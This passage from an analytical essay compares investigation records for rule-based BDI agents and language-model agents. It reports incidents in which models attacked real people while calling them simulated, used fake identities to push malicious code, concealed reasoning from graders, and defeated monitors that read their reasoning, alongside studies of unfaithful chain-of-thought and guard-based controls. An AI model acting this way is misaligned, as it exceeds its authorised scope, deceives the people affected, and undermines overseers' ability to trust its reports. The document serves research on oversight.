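In the false-percept case, the agent chose correctly based on wrong information. Entry 5 shows that it believed `way_clear` when it entered, and entry 3 shows why that belief was false. A human driver who half-noticed something on the main road and pulled out without a second look would be careless, and the manufacturer built a car that did much the same. Whether the manufacturer was negligent depends on its test results. If, say, one in five detections discarded in testing had turned out to be a real cyclist, the 0.60 threshold would be very hard to defend, since looking again would have delayed the car by only a few seconds.

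For the faulty plan, suppose a programmer left `way_clear` out of the guard of plan 4, which enters the junction, and placed plan 4 above plan 3, which waits. Entry 3 now shows a confidence of 0.93, and the engine correctly withholds `way_clear`. In entry 5 the agent believes only `at_line` and `looked`, but it chooses plan 4 and enters. Plan 3's guard was also true, but Gwendolen takes the first applicable plan in the file. Perception worked, and the programmers are at fault.

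The manufacturer would have little excuse, because either model checking or a road test at any busy junction would have caught the mistake. Investigators could compare the software hash in the log with the hash of the file the engineers had checked, to see whether the manufacturer had released a different file. If the hashes match, the investigators should ask how the program passed the checks.

A wrongly formalised rule is the hardest error to detect. Suppose the team had defined a safe gap as four seconds instead of five. Entry 3 again shows a confidence of 0.93, but this time the engine sends `way_clear` because the cyclist is 4.4 seconds away. The agent follows its plans perfectly, and an automatic check of the log would find no violation if it used the same four-second definition.

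Rule 170 doesn't specify a number of seconds, so the investigator has to show that four were too few. According to entries 5 and 7, the car issued `enter` at 12.2 seconds and was still crossing at 16.4, so it needed more than 4.2 seconds to clear the junction. A four-second gap was therefore unsafe, and the manufacturer could have discovered this by timing the car. The manufacturer would have a better defence if a public body had published the four-second figure, but that body would then have to explain its choice.

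Without entry 3, the first and third versions would look identical, because both would show the agent receiving `way_clear`, believing it and entering. Investigators wouldn't know whether to blame the confidence threshold or the definition of a safe gap. If they had only the car's movements and camera images, all three versions would look like a car pulling out in front of a cyclist.

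## Doing the same for agents built on language models

A language model produces text in response to text. Developers turn one into an agent by running it in a loop. The model reads its instructions and a transcript of the task so far, then writes its reasoning and a tool call, which is a request for ordinary software to act, for example by searching the web or running a command. The software adds the result to the transcript, and the model reads it all again.

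If the invented car worked this way, it would have no plan 4 and no guard. The Gwendolen agent couldn't choose plan 4 without the belief `way_clear`. The language model might write "no vehicles or cyclists approaching, safe to proceed" before calling `enter`, but it could have made the same call after writing something else or nothing at all. By Shoham's test, the sentence counts as a belief only if it helped to produce the call. The log contains no evidence that it did, though an investigator could easily take the sentence for the belief `way_clear`.

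### What a record can still contain

Engineers can log everything that passes between the model and other software, and protect that log with hash chains as they would any other log. For some of an investigator's questions, it is as useful as a BDI record.

| Question | Record of a BDI agent | Record of a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| What information did it receive? | Percepts | All text and images sent to the model |
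| What did it do? | Actions and outcomes | Tool calls, their results and any messages |
| What was it allowed to do? | Guards and legal rules | Permissions set in the surrounding software |
| Which version was running? | Hashes of each component | Model version and settings |
| What did it take to be true? | Stored beliefs | No reliable answer, only what it wrote |
| What was it committed to doing? | Stored intentions | No reliable answer |
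| Why did it reject another option? | The guard that was false, or the order of the plans | No answer, because there is no list of options |
| What would it have done if one fact had been different? | Usually one rerun, or a solver's answer for every case | A rate, estimated from many reruns |

The last answer is a rate because models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions.

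Even the first row takes some care, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. On long tasks, the software periodically replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary, a step called compaction. Everything the model does afterwards depends on that summary, so the record should keep each summary along with the text it replaced. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell where a mistake was introduced.

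A company that rents a model over the internet can't store a copy, so an investigator can rerun the same version later only if the developer has kept it. Some developers also release only a summary of the model's reasoning.

### Written reasons and real causes

The model's reasoning would fill several of the gaps in the table if investigators could trust it. Researchers can test its reliability by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the change appears in the reasoning.

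Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. They looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer, so they knew it was a cause. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more honest. The team also trained models on tasks where a hidden shortcut earned full marks. The models learned to use the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

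These models are old, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. Written reasoning is probably more informative on hard tasks, where the model needs notes to reach the answer. But the experiments show that a plausible explanation can omit the real cause.

Another approach is to look inside the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal numbers in words and another to rebuild the numbers from the description. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must carry some of the same information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model internally treated the situation as a test without mentioning it. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding rather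 than true descriptions, the team checked its findings with other methods.

*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the American security institute IST, describes a similar gap during the training of another Anthropic model. The model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from the program that graded it, but left this out of its written notes.

It is harder to find out how common such gaps are. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's internal readings of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, these readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. Neither figure separates cases where the model wrote about the test from cases where it didn't, so neither measures unfaithful reasoning.

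### The UK AI Security Institute's July incident

The best-documented investigation of a language-model agent followed an accident during safety testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well several models could hack. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off some of the developers' safeguards.

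AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems on 28 July 2026, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The technical report, quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two exercises. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) concluded that it had caused no real-world harm.

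The transcript showed what Mythos 5 had done and contained an explanation, because the model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In a BDI log, that would look like the invented car's false belief that the way was clear. Mythos 5 would then be "innocent" in Fisher and colleagues' sense, and engineers would only have to give it better information. But AISI wrote in its technical report that it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people.

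### Replaying the incident with facts changed

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the explanation by rerunning the decision:

1. They took the transcript up to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and compacted it into a summary.
2. They corrected wording in the summary that described real people as simulated.
3. They added up to 16 facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.
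4. In some runs they let the model carry on for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access made up the tool results. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer.

They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of added facts, from none to all 16. A run counted as continuing the attack if the model carried out, attempted or prepared for a harmful action.

Once about four facts had been added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it kept attacking just as often. With all 16 facts, it attacked in all 25 runs. A model that attacked 90% of the time would have about a 7% chance of doing the same, so Mythos 5's true attack rate must be very high but could be below 100%.

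The added facts changed the model's answers but not its actions. In BDI terms, "the target is simulated" doesn't seem to have been in the guard. An investigator who accepted the written explanation would have corrected the false belief, but the model would probably have acted the same way on the next run.

A direct instruction worked much better. When the summary also contained a section with an instruction not to attack, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still alarming given an explicit ban, and with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

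Other models had the same problem to a lesser extent. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people, while the seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. This gap between what models did and what they said depended partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models. Asking about harm may draw a model's attention to something it wasn't considering, so its answer isn't a reliable guide to what influenced it earlier.

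The models' written reasoning mentioned harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Another was that the project matched the theme of the exercise, but Mythos 5 had found it by searching for that theme. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that would let the task continue. Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability probably isn't the cause. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training encouraged it by rewarding completed tasks, though they didn't have the training data to check.

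Their study has a few weaknesses. The replay began when the attack was ready to launch, so it shows why Mythos 5 didn't stop but reveals less about why it started. The models sometimes suspected they were in a simulation, which was true in the replay. Much of the evidence is text written by the models under investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that they couldn't have understood the incident at all without the written reasoning.

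### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October, the same day as AISI's short account. Anthropic counted nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny reports that the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

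The two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. AISI's evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. In 100 further simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer models also suspected a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

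In July, Anthropic had given a similar explanation for other security exercises, reporting that Claude models attacked real systems because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it admitted that it had been wrong to state the models' beliefs so firmly when its only evidence was their own written account.

Anthropic's replays of those incidents gave different results for different models. In one incident, Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public code library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. In the replays, clearer signs that it was on the real internet made it acknowledge possible harm more often, but its actions didn't meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, each shown one piece of the evidence on its own, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Mythos 5 was also more likely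 to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had assumed that a real company was part of its exercise. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked significantly less often. The stated assumption seems to have influenced the model's decision, so replays can support a model's explanation as well as undermine it.

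The third model, an internal one, stopped its attack as soon as it realised the target was real, but in most reruns it carried on attacking. Anyone who read only the first transcript would wrongly conclude that the model could be relied on to stop.

These replays took many runs, full transcripts and access to the exact models. An injured person's lawyer would have none of this without the developer's help. Developers can also miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. It found that incident in August among transcripts it was gathering for an outside investigator.

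### Letting explicit rules have the last word

Anthropic also tested which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that review the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. New monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. This is a good reason to check what an agent is about to do instead of its justification.

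A BDI agent can act as a governor for the language model, using a plan like this invented one:

```
+proposed(Action, Target) : { B permitted(Action), B in_scope(Target) } <- carry_out(Action, Target);
```

The log would show the proposal and the value of each condition. In the July incident, this plan would have blocked the code submission however convincing the model's reasoning was, as long as `in_scope` came from AISI's own list of targets. If the model could add that belief itself, the guard would depend on the model's bad arguments.

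Some designs give the model more influence than this. Agiollo and Omicini describe a proposal by Ricci and colleagues for "generative" BDI agents, in which generative AI helps manage the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. Such an agent could handle situations its programmers hadn't foreseen, but a belief written by the model would need as much checking as the action it permits. The survey isn't designed to measure how much a symbolic layer reduces performance, so the case for these hybrids rests mainly on their design. Their clearest drawback is that someone has to write the conditions for every type of action.

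*Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* reports measurements of a related design that has no beliefs or plans. Programmers use its language, Touba, to declare each agent's task, tools and resource limits, and which actions need human approval. A small program called a kernel checks every tool call against these declarations before running it. The paper proves that a model of the kernel never lets a forbidden call through, whatever the language model writes, provided the checks are correct and no call can bypass them.

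The experiment compared five methods on seven business tasks. Each method attempted every task five times with each of seven language models, making 35 attempts per model. The main version of Touba completed all 35 with six models and 30 with the seventh, which equalled or beat every other method. Another version, which had the same permissions but made the models present their decisions differently, completed between 21 and 35 per model. So the checks didn't noticeably reduce the number of attempts completed, but the format of the decisions may have affected it quite a lot. With only seven tasks, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

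The guarantee also has limits. If a false invoice leads a model to attempt a payment that its permissions allow, the kernel lets the payment through. The proof doesn't cover what a tool does while running, several agents sharing authority at the same time, or missing and altered logs. The record shows who was allowed to do what, but not why the model attempted it.

Other systems add rules to existing agents without a new language. Progent checks the name and details of each tool call against written policies, and requires approval before anyone widens the agent's privileges. CaMeL also tracks where data came from, so that text on a web page can't redirect an agent that is only supposed to read it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. That loss seems reasonable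 for an agent that handles money or private messages, but harder to justify for one that only drafts text.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

When investigators can't inspect an agent's program, they can try to infer its aims from its behaviour. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this without access to the agent's code, internal state or training rewards. An analyst first reduces each situation to a few simple descriptions. Software then counts how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and which situation follows. The analyst suggests possible desires, such as delivering soup, and the software calculates how strongly the agent's behaviour in each situation indicates each desire.

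Suppose observers watched a closed driving system at a junction 200 times with a cyclist approaching, and it waited 190 times. The estimated chance of entering would be:

P(*enter* | *at_line*, *cyclist_near*) = 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05

This suggests that the system normally aims to give way, and that a car which pulled out was behaving unusually. It doesn't explain why the car pulled out that time.

The method's main drawback is a trade-off between readable explanations and accurate ones. A few broad descriptions keep the graph understandable but may merge quite different situations. Detailed descriptions are more accurate, but they make the graph hard to read and leave fewer examples of each situation. Having so few examples would be a serious problem for a language-model agent, which may never see the same transcript twice. The analyst also has to think of the right desires. The software can help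 by identifying behaviour that none of the suggested desires explains, but Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that attributing intentions to opaque agents can be dangerous.

AISI used similar reasoning on a smaller scale in its replays. Mythos 5 kept attacking as the facts about its target changed. This fits an aim of finishing the exercise much better than an aim of attacking only simulated people.

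### Narrow agents and open-ended work

Supporters of language-model agents can argue that BDI agents are too narrow to replace them. A BDI agent usually does only what its programmers wrote plans for. In Anthropic's incidents, the models worked on unfamiliar networks for 10 to 34 hours at a time, and nobody could have listed every useful step in advance. Requiring a readable and verified reason for every step would rule out most of what people want language-model agents for. Supporters can also argue that courts judge people's intent even though people can't prove their reasons either.

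The opposing view is that open-ended agents can't yet give evidence of their reasons, only text that resembles it. A witness's account is useful partly because it usually has some connection with what the witness was thinking, but in AISI's replays, Mythos 5's account could change completely while its behaviour stayed the same. Agiollo and Omicini object to dropping explicit beliefs and goals for a more practical reason. They accept that doing so may do no harm in a simple system with a few agents, but think it weakens the engineering of anything larger.

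Both sides have a point, but they are mostly talking about different decisions. Entering a junction involves few options, happens hundreds of times a day and can kill someone, so there is little to gain from using a model's judgement instead of a guard that engineers can check. A coding agent needs far more freedom, but only a few of its actions, such as publishing software or spending money, can seriously affect outsiders. Developers could put explicit rules on those actions and leave the rest to the model. Investigators could then tell from the log whether each of those actions was allowed. If a permitted action still hurt someone and a court needed to know what the agent was trying to do, they would have to rely on replays.
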